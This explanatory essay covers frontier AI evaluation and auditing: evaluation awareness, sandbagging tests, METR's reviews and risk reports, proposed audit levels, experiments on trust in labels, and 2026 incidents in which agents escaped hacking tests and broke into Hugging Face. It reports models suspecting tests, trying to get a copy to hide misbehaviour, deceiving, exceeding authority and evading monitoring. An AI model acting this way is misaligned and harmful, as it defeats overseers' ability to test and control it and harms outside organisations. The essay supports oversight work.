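A test will not resemble real use if the model can tell the two apart and behaves better when it is being tested. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness". Suppose a model recognises half the 300 runs as tests and always behaves well in those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Only the other 150 runs are then evidence about how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate doubles to about 2%, or 20,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises every test, the 300 clean runs give no upper bound.

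Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or failing on purpose. According to OpenAI's guide, Apollo gave the model a reason to sandbag by creating a situation in which it understood that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 showed little sign of sandbagging, scoring 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of these runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour, compared with none in the control runs. It may therefore have answered honestly only because it suspected a trap.

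METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this behaviour somewhat reassuring because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR credited OpenAI with not training the model to make its chain of thought look better, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

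This argument depends on the model being bad at hiding misbehavior. METR expects to worry more if later models appear much better behaved, because they may have learned to avoid detection. An outside evaluator who got a clean result could not then tell whether the model was safe or deceptive. METR concludes that a traditional test before release cannot settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

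## From testing models to auditing companies, 2026

In their 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues wanted outsiders to examine the whole company. A test before release examines one model, but much of what could go wrong lies elsewhere. Thieves could copy a model's weights. Staff could give an unreleased model access to internal systems that no customer's version can reach. Managers could overrule the safety team or take weeks to respond when a model misbehaves. An evaluator who tests only the public product would see none of these problems.

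### How an accurate test can mislead

An auditor can accurately assess one part of a company and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

A developer runs many models at once, including research models and versions made for particular customers, so testing only the best-behaved one can mislead. A clean result for the flagship reveals little about an internal tool with wider permissions. Results can also go out of date within days, because the same model can behave differently once the company adds a tool or loosens a filter, and the company may start sending some users to a different model.

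Auditors can also make mistakes by judging parts of a system separately. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help someone who spreads the request over several. Auditors may overestimate risk too, since strong controls can make a model with alarming abilities fairly safe to use. A company may also protect its public service well but its stored weights badly. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

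There are good reasons to look beyond the model, but a company is harder to judge. Anyone can see whether an attack made a chatbot reveal a password, whereas two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company has a good safety culture. Brundage and colleagues concede that there are no agreed detailed criteria for these audits, and no agreed way to combine the findings into one judgement. When they wrote, they knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

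### What the auditor would examine

A frontier AI audit verifies a company's own claims about safety and security, and also evaluates its systems and practices against outside standards. Verification alone is not enough because a company could pass by claiming almost nothing. For example, an auditor could truthfully confirm that staff "thought about safety" before a release, but the public would learn nothing useful from this.

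The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car accidents, and those that did little harm.

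They deliberately left out broader changes to society, including economic transformation and the loss of skills as people hand analytical work to machines. Someone whose main worry about AI is losing their job would therefore learn nothing about that risk from even a perfect audit.

Auditors would examine the company's models and software, how its people make decisions, and its computing hardware. The 2020 proposals had already identified hardware as a way to detect undisclosed work.

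Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more, but they argue that publication can't replace confidential review. Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, and only experts can interpret much of the rest. A reviewer therefore has to read the material in private and tell the public what it shows. The reviewer can also say whether the company's redactions were justified.

The public must then trust the auditor's reading of documents it can't see. As partial protection, the proposal would have the company publish a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair, and arbitrators would settle disputes about redactions. For some claims, zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for a trusted reader. They let a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing anything else, but they still take too much computation for practical use at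 this scale. They also work only for precise statements, which rules out claims such as "our managers take safety seriously."

The access rules protect both sides. Auditors might work on monitored devices or inside the company's offices so that they can't leak what they see. The company must not watch the tests or train its models on them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors may already do, because otherwise a company with something to hide would do best to refuse.

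### One claim at four levels

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They give cost estimates with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time | What the auditor works from | What the audit could still miss | Possible cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Ordinary queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, the company's word | Undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
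| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view inside the models, full safety documents, computing records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden training, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model and the right to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
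| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several separate audit teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records, checks on the chips | Methods of evasion that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

A developer might claim, "We have never trained a model that can reliably help with a new kind of cyberattack." At AAL-1, auditors might spend three weeks sending requests to the company's main model, with and without its safety filters. The proposal's sample conclusion is that they found no evidence that "the system" can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. But the auditors tested only one of the models covered by the developer's claim. For the others they rely on a signed statement from the company, so a developer that had secretly trained a more dangerous model would still pass.

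At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's tests, which could reveal if the company had reported only its best results. At AAL-3, they would also account for the company's computing power, so a large secret training run would probably show up as a gap in the records.

An AAL-4 audit is designed for a developer that will cheat if it can. Auditors would use records that the company can't alter unnoticed to establish what its chips had been used for. They would also take sample chips apart to look for tampering, visit data centres at short notice and pay employees who reported undeclared computing. The developer would have to hide a secret model from all of these checks, so the auditors could draw conclusions about every model it had trained. They would still have to test each model with methods that may not reveal everything it can do, so AAL-4 is better at finding hidden models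 than hidden abilities.

No such audit was possible in 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. In the meantime, they recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

These levels describe how sure the auditor is of its conclusion, but the public could easily misread them as safety grades. An auditor could be very sure that a company's safeguards are poor. A company that advertised an "AAL-2 audit" without giving the conclusion would be safety-washing.

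### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The evaluator METR had already begun to review a company's reasoning as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues count its first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what was withheld from the public. But it had to accept many of Anthropic's answers in good faith, and a developer determined to deceive the reviewers probably could have.

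Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed two versions of it, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but criticised its reasoning in several places. In both reviews, METR disagreed most with Anthropic about the "sensitivity" of its alignment assessment, which roughly means how likely the assessment was to detect a model with bad intentions. Anthropic's revisions between the two versions did not resolve this disagreement.

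METR's sharpest criticism concerned a separate document, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. One section argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, badly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of the work.

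METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field. A company could accurately quote METR's agreement while leaving out its criticism. Readers need both, because a developer that reaches the right conclusion through a bad argument may be wrong next time.

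Anthropic prepared changes in response, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account, expecting the public report to adopt them in substance. In that second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still found the support for the conclusion inadequate. METR published both reviews and advised readers to use the original. This was valuable because auditors often let a company correct problems before they publish, which is good for safety but keeps readers of the final report from seeing how well the company did unaided.

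### Four companies in one report

In these reviews, METR judged arguments that Anthropic had chosen to make. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI its own questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models themselves.

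METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

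METR judged what agents could do from six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. It judged what agents might try to do from public reports and incidents the companies had privately disclosed to it. Agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. METR also studied the companies' safeguards, in one case by having a researcher work inside Anthropic. It found that monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

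A test of a single released model could not have supported these conclusions, since many of them concerned unreleased models and the systems that monitor them. METR thought reviewing a company periodically was much more promising than assessing each model at release. But even when reviewing companies, it took some things on trust, such as their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

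In a progress report for its supporters, METR calls the work "the most rigorous independent assessment" of its kind to date. That may be right, but METR is judging its own work. The summary also doesn't identify the companies with weaker monitoring, so the public can learn a good deal from it about the industry but much less about which developer deserves more trust.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Companies have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The same page lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026.

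### Laws and codes that call for auditors

A company that volunteers for audits can also stop. It may pay for an audit while a less careful competitor pays nothing, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues think markets alone may not be enough. Illinois has taken the most direct approach with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028.

Two California bills, in their 2025 versions, dealt with the supply of auditors. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct. The public could use the register to see who the auditors are, but not whether they are competent. SB 813 would have the state designate private organisations to certify developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in court if its AI caused harm.

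A liability shield could persuade companies to accept scrutiny, but it could also do damage. Brundage and colleagues take no position on liability shields in general. They warn that giving a developer a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off, because the developer would have less reason to prevent harm and the public would have no better evidence of safety.

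In the European Union, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on the market. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The requirement applies only to the extent that a company can find qualified evaluators. That could become a large exception, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations doing this work employ only a few hundred people full-time.

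The public value of a compulsory audit depends on who accredits the auditor, who sees the report and who pays. The 2026 proposal recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to handle accreditation, with the power to inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's credentials. A government would approve its standards, and its board would have "significant representation", possibly a majority, from outside the AI and auditing industries. The audited company's board and executives would see the full report, as would regulators in some cases. Companies also make some disclosures privately to regulators under the European code. The proposal recommends more research on who should pay for audits.

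### When the client pays the auditor

The usual objection to private audits is that an auditor who depends on a company for money will avoid upsetting it. The best-known example is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts while selling it consulting services. Brundage and colleagues use Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, to show what can happen when auditors rely on a few large clients.

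Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Companies continued to pay their own auditors, but the act restricted the consulting those auditors could sell them and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and discipline them.

Twenty years later, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022, the second annual rise in a row. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were false, because the auditor may have gathered too little evidence for an opinion that was correct. Inspectors also tend to select riskier audits, so the rate may not represent all audits. We can't tell from the figure whether the reforms improved auditing, because the PCAOB did not exist before Enron and there is no earlier figure to compare. But it does show that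 a great deal of poor work survived the reforms, and that publishing inspection failures is valuable because investors would otherwise not know about them.

Better evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from outside finance. Brundage and colleagues cite a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

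This result supports the objection to auditors whom the client chooses and pays, but it also shows that a different arrangement can make audits work. The result may not carry over fully to AI, because checking a company's safety argument a second time takes another expert with the same confidential access, while anyone with the right instrument can recheck a chimney's emissions. The oversight body in the 2026 proposal could have a separate auditor repeat some audits.

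Other professions limit the share of an auditor's fees that may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. There may be too few frontier developers for this to work, since an auditor would need seven equally large clients to get below 15% and ten to reach 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI might have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. They would also forbid lead auditors from directly owning shares in a developer they audit.

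Insurers could pay the auditors instead, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance could make safety-washing less attractive for the same reason. But an insurer cares mainly about the claims it would have to pay. It has little reason to investigate the risk of a catastrophe that its policies exclude or that would bankrupt it anyway, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI. A levy on the industry, with a regulator or independent body choosing the auditors, would fund audits of those risks too and would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

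Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR depends on developers for future access. If someone other than the developer assigned auditors and the law guaranteed their access, the developer could not punish them for a bad report by withholding its next model.

### Whether audits make companies more believable

Citing four studies, Brundage and his co-authors also write that research "across multiple industries consistently shows" that auditing makes an organisation's claims seem more credible than self-reporting alone. They don't name the industries or say whose opinions the studies measured. The second omission matters because a professional investor who reads audited accounts knows roughly what an auditor does, but most people who hear that an AI company has been audited do not.

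The claim is also about perceived credibility, and people can believe a bad audit. Investors believed Enron's accounts partly because Arthur Andersen had signed them. A study could therefore correctly find that audits raise perceived credibility even if the audits were worthless.

Many people believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less. The same misunderstanding about AI audits could harm careful companies as well as careless ones. In 2008, baby formula contaminated with the chemical melamine put thousands of Chinese babies in hospital. Distrust spread from the guilty producer to the rest of the Chinese dairy industry and lasted at least a decade, despite government recalls meant to protect the public. If people took an AI audit as a guarantee, a serious accident at one audited developer could similarly discredit the audits of all the others.

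## Experiments on whether audits and labels raise trust

Since 2023, several experiments have tested whether people trust an AI system more when they learn that someone has checked it. Few people will ever read an audit report, so most of these experiments test certification labels, which tell consumers that a product has met some standard, as organic labels do for food. In most of the studies, labels raised trust in the product. There is much less evidence on whether they raise trust in the company behind it, and the one label study that measured opinions of the brand found no effect.

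### Labels on fictional products

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others in Switzerland, a sample that matched the national census. Labels significantly increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them. The effect was larger when more was at stake, for example when the AI screened job applicants instead of recommending music.

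The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about how well the model performed were harder to address this way. The most serious worries about frontier developers are closer to those about performance, because they concern what a model can do and how it behaves.

Three experiments by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, give a better idea of the size of the effect. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used "MyJob", a fictional AI system that decides who gets an interview. In the third experiment, half of them considered a music recommender instead. The researchers showed a random selection of participants a "trustworthy AI" label. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate the system's competence, its goodwill and integrity, and their own intention to use such systems. The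 table gives the difference in average rating between people who saw a label and people who didn't.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Competence | Goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 128, mostly in Germany | Simple badge | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, mostly in Germany | Simple badge | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | The same 232 | Badge listing seven principles | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
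| 3 | 846, nearly all in the UK | Badge listing seven principles | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The third experiment deserves the most weight. Its sample was the largest and roughly matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, whereas the researchers recruited for the first two through social media and direct messages. The badge raised perceived competence by 0.79 points, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a badge and a paragraph of text. But the same badge raised it by 2.63 points in the second experiment, and the simple badge's effect was twice as large in the second experiment as in the first. Labels raised trust in every experiment, but the effects varied too much to support a single estimate of their size.

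The third experiment also contradicts part of the Swiss result, because the label raised trust by about as much for the music recommender as for the job system. The label's effect on perceived competence differed between the two by an estimated 0.04 points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.36), so a large difference is unlikely.

In the third experiment, participants read that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts verified that the system met certain criteria. They did not learn who paid the panel, what it could inspect or how often it rejected applicants. People in the comparison group read that their system "has not received a certification label". De Almeida and colleagues included this statement so that everyone knew such labels existed. But companies rarely announce that they have not been audited, so the experiment may overstate how much a label would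 raise trust in an ordinary market.

Participants in the third experiment also rated another system, which had no label. Those who had seen a label on one system rated the unlabelled one's competence 0.30 points lower than participants who had seen no labels did. Audits of some AI developers might therefore reduce trust in the others. That could push reluctant companies to accept an audit, but it would also hurt careful companies still waiting for one.

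### Labels with several levels

A badge that is either present or absent can't show that a product did badly, so the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer tested labels with three levels, similar to the ratings on some European food packaging. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025), Pfeuffer showed 102 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants rated low, intermediate or high for data security and privacy. Participants trusted products with higher ratings more and felt less anxious about them. Anxiety is related to perceived risk, but these participants were judging individual products, so their answers are little evidence of whether they expected AI as a whole to turn out well.

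*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) repeated the test on 100 people in Germany and Austria with a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness. A higher rating again raised trust, and also raised people's intention to use the product and the price they would pay. Advertising slogans made no difference, but they were generic and promised convenience, so this doesn't show that a company's safety claims would fail too.

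In both studies, people trusted products without a label about as much as products with an intermediate rating. A company with a poor product would therefore do better with no label than with a red one, and Pfeuffer argues that labels should be compulsory.

Participants in the 2026 study knew which principles the label covered but not what separated green from yellow. Pfeuffer left out the thresholds to measure the effect of the label alone. People therefore let the colour guide their trust without knowing how it was decided. This is encouraging if the rating is strict and honest, because people can use it without special knowledge. But a company with a lenient certifier might gain just as much trust as one with a strict certifier.

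### Who issues the label

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) provides the main contrary result. Seals on AI systems generally did not affect participants' trust, though trust did increase when participants trusted the institution that had issued the seal. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

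Avin and colleagues expected this in 2021, writing that audits can add to trust only if people trust the auditors. The need for trust in the auditor may also explain part of the conflict with the other studies. De Almeida and colleagues described the issuer favourably to participants, many of whom may have believed the description. An evaluator that most people have never heard of would not come with such a description.

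People may also want a check without understanding it, and what they say they want is a poor guide to whether a seal will change their trust. Participants in the study by Wischnewski and colleagues most wanted a seal to offer verification of the AI system, but they understood verification seals least. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of software that gives investment advice, cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used such software said certification was very important when looking for a financial adviser.

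Preferences about who issues a certification are clearer, but not very strong. Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked 404 people in the UK about AI used for eight purposes, such as allocating social housing, reading medical scans and setting insurance prices. Each participant considered one kind of certifier and rated their approval from 1 to 7.

| Certifier | Average approval |
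| --- | --- |
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself, against an industry standard | 4.17 |

The two non-profit certifiers averaged 4.63 and the two for-profit ones 4.18, a statistically significant gap of just under a third of a standard deviation. Most of that gap comes from the government certifier's higher rating. The difference between a non-governmental organisation and a commercial auditor was not significant, so the study only weakly supports the idea that an evaluator such as METR gains public approval by being a non-profit.

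The bottom two rows matter more for verification. People approved of a company certifying itself about as much as they approved of a commercial outsider doing it. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference. All participants were also told that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards, which made self-certification look more rigorous than it often is. These figures measure approval of a certifier, not whether its certificate would raise trust in the product or the company, or lower the perceived risk of AI.

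### From the product to the company

Of these label experiments, only Pfeuffer's 2026 study measured opinions of the brand as well as the product. After participants judged the fridges and voice assistants, they rated the logo of each fictional brand from very negative to very positive. Labels raised trust in the products but did not improve ratings of the brands. Pfeuffer reports a Bayes factor of 0.04, which means the data were about 25 times more likely if labels had no effect on brand ratings than if they had one.

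This fits the distinction between trusting a product and trusting its maker, but it is weak evidence about well-known companies. Participants had seen each of 16 made-up logos only once, next to one product, and might not have remembered which label went with which logo. Pfeuffer thinks a single pairing may be too little for an effect to appear and suggests testing repeated exposure. Rating a logo also differs from deciding whether a company is honest.

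Answers to questions about honesty and motives may be harder to influence. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) tested the effect of merely calling the AI in cars trustworthy. One question was whether such technologies refrain from abusing the information and advantage they have over their users. The word "trustworthy" had no significant effect on the answers (p = 0.27), although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest increase.

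Xu and Dong (2026), in *The responsibility to inform*, came closer to an AI developer's situation by testing what companies say about themselves. They showed 270 people in the United States and 275 in China messages from AI companies that were either more or less transparent. The more transparent messages made people more willing to engage with the company's AI products. In both countries, this effect worked through people's sense that the company gave them substantial information and accepted accountability, but not significantly through their sense that it let the public take part. This gives developers some reason to doubt that consultations will win people over.

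The breakdown is less certain than the overall effect. Xu and Dong assigned the messages at random but couldn't assign people's impressions of them, so something else about a participant could have influenced both those impressions and their readiness to engage with a product. That readiness also differs from trust in the developer, because someone can be ready to use a chatbot without trusting the company that makes it.

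The messages also came from the companies, and no outside party had checked them. The experiment therefore shows that disclosure can help a company attract users, but it does not show that people can tell a truthful disclosure from one that is merely well written.

### What people prefer in AI regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (July 2026) reported a much larger experiment, on a different question, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each country had at least 2,000 participants, with quotas for age, gender and education.

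In this method, called a conjoint experiment, people compare pairs of options that differ in several features at once. Here the options were hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to government or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Participants chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

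The main measure is the marginal mean. For a feature *a*, such as "puts safety first", it is

MM(a) = number of times people chose a proposal with *a* ÷ number of times they saw a proposal with *a*

Because people choose one proposal from each pair, a feature that makes no difference has a marginal mean of 50%. The other features vary independently, so on average they don't favour either side. The researchers can therefore estimate how much each feature matters without asking people to explain their choices, which people often do badly.

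Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were each around three points.

These averages combine countries with different preferences. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between government and companies, even across all seven countries combined.

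A preference for public oversight doesn't show how much someone trusts companies. Airline passengers can trust an airline and still want a regulator to inspect its aircraft, while other people may want government in charge because they think companies will cut corners. The survey's own data support separating trust in companies from support for oversight, because people's trust in technology firms had no significant association with their support for regulating AI. Their trust in government had no significant association with it either.

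Participants also never saw the result of a check. A person might prefer government oversight and still be just as suspicious of a developer after government inspectors approved it. The experiment compared government oversight with self-regulation by technology companies, so it provides little evidence about independent private auditors.

### Bad news and precautions

Older research on other technologies gives reasons to doubt that verification will easily win trust. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (Slovic, 1993) describes a study in which students judged how 45 hypothetical news events would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it. Slovic argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create, partly because bad news tends to be a definite event, such as an accident, while good news is often just the absence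 of one. Most passed audits are good news of this less definite kind, since they mainly show that no problem was found.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events had more effect on trust than positive ones. But people with clear views for or against the technology tended to interpret events in line with those views, which explained much of the difference. People in the middle still gave more weight to bad news. If the same is true of AI, an audit would change people's trust least when its result contradicts the view they already hold of the industry.

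Telling people about precautions can also make them more worried. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) reported this effect in experiments on the electromagnetic fields from mobile phone technology. People may reasonably infer from the precautions that the technology could be harmful.

The finding only partly held up. Wiedemann and colleagues ran a larger experiment in nine countries and reported in *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (2013) that the effect was weaker and varied by country. They still found no support for the idea that news of precautions reassured people.

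An AI developer that invites outside evaluators into its offices could similarly lead some people to conclude that the company is responsible, and others to conclude, perhaps correctly, that its models must be dangerous if they need so much oversight.

Certification may also make people lose more trust when an AI system later fails. OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarises AI research, describes an experiment in which people reacted worse to unreliable AI if it had been certified. The certificate had raised their expectations, so the poor performance disappointed them more and their trust fell further. This account is secondhand and shouldn't carry much weight, but it is consistent with the worry that people will mistake an AI audit for a guarantee.

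### Would the results hold for frontier developers?

No published randomised experiment appears to have tested whether seeing a real audit or safety disclosure from a frontier developer makes people trust that company more. The evidence for such an effect comes from studies of fictional products, and there are several reasons to expect the effect to be smaller in real life.

Participants knew nothing about MyJob or the imaginary fridges except what the researchers told them, so a label could easily change their minds. Many people already have opinions about OpenAI, Google or Meta and have read about lawsuits, election spending and earlier broken promises, none of which a label on a new model would address.

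Nobody contradicted the labels in these experiments either. When a real evaluator publishes a report, critics can question the evaluator's independence and journalists can point out what the report left out. The findings may also be mixed, as when METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research in 2026 but not the argument for it. A green light can't convey a mixed result, so experiments that use green lights can't show how people would react to one.

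The label experiments measured trust in the same session in which people saw the label, but a developer needs trust that lasts for months as other news arrives. If an unaudited competitor has an accident, people may lose trust in audited companies too, just as Chinese consumers lost trust in dairies that had not sold contaminated milk.

Other differences could make the effect larger. People would see a real audit programme many times, whereas Pfeuffer's participants saw each pairing of label and brand only once. An auditor that had publicly given a well-known company a failing result might become more credible than any foundation invented for an experiment. Real audits could also influence people who never see them, because regulators, investors and business customers may read the reports and act on them.

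### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test the step from products to companies with documents that already exist. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report would suit the purpose because it contains both agreement and criticism, so nobody would need to deceive participants with a made-up audit. The researchers would assign a large sample of adults at random to five groups:

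| Group | What they would read |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | An article on an unrelated subject |
| 2 | The company's safety claim in its own words |
| 3 | The claim, and the fact that an outside evaluator agreed with it |
| 4 | The same, plus the evaluator's criticisms |
| 5 | The same as group 4, plus who paid, what the evaluator could see and who controlled publication |

Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show whether a check adds anything to the company's own claims. Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show whether open criticism reduces trust in the company or makes the review more believable. The fifth group would show whether people care about the terms of the review once someone explains them. Half of each group would also read a critical news story about the company to counter the good news.

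All participants would then answer separate questions about the product, the company and the risks of AI, and the same questions about a competitor that the text had not mentioned. The researchers would ask again a month later. They should also observe a choice with real consequences, such as which company's product participants take as part of their payment, because what people do may differ from what they say. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* raises this possibility for investors.

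The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people in each group. For an effect as large as the one on perceived competence in the UK label experiment, about 0.66, this comes to only 36. But a sensible plan would allow for a much smaller effect on a famous company. If *d* is 0.1, each group needs about 1,570 people, or 7,850 in all. Finding out whether the critical story changes the effect of the audit by that same amount would take four times as many, and some participants would drop out before the second round of questions.

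Even this experiment could show that audits raise trust without showing that people trust the right companies. To test that, researchers would need to vary the quality of the review. Nobody knows how often real evaluators pass false claims, so a fictional company would be better here. Participants could be told that the company's claim had a 50% chance of being true and that it had then passed a review. One group would see the pass rates of the lenient reviewers in the earlier Bayes' rule example, and the other would see those of the strict reviewers. The first group should end up about 51% confident in the claim and the second about 83%. If both groups gave similar answers, a developer would have little public trust to gain by choosing the stricter reviewer.

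## The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 and the outside investigations

AI developers tell the public that they test dangerous models in isolation and under close watch. In 2026, AI agents escaped several of these tests and broke into other organisations' computers, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check this claim against what happened. A long delay in discovering an incident suggests that the developer was not watching closely, and a long delay in announcing it after discovery suggests a lack of openness.

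### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that people share, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and it had already gone to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the attack.

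OpenAI gave its full account on 26 August in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. They got onto the internet, found exposed login details and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Most of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

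OpenAI's account also includes several warnings that came before the attack:

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission and posting on an improvised message board |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut the service down |
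| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |
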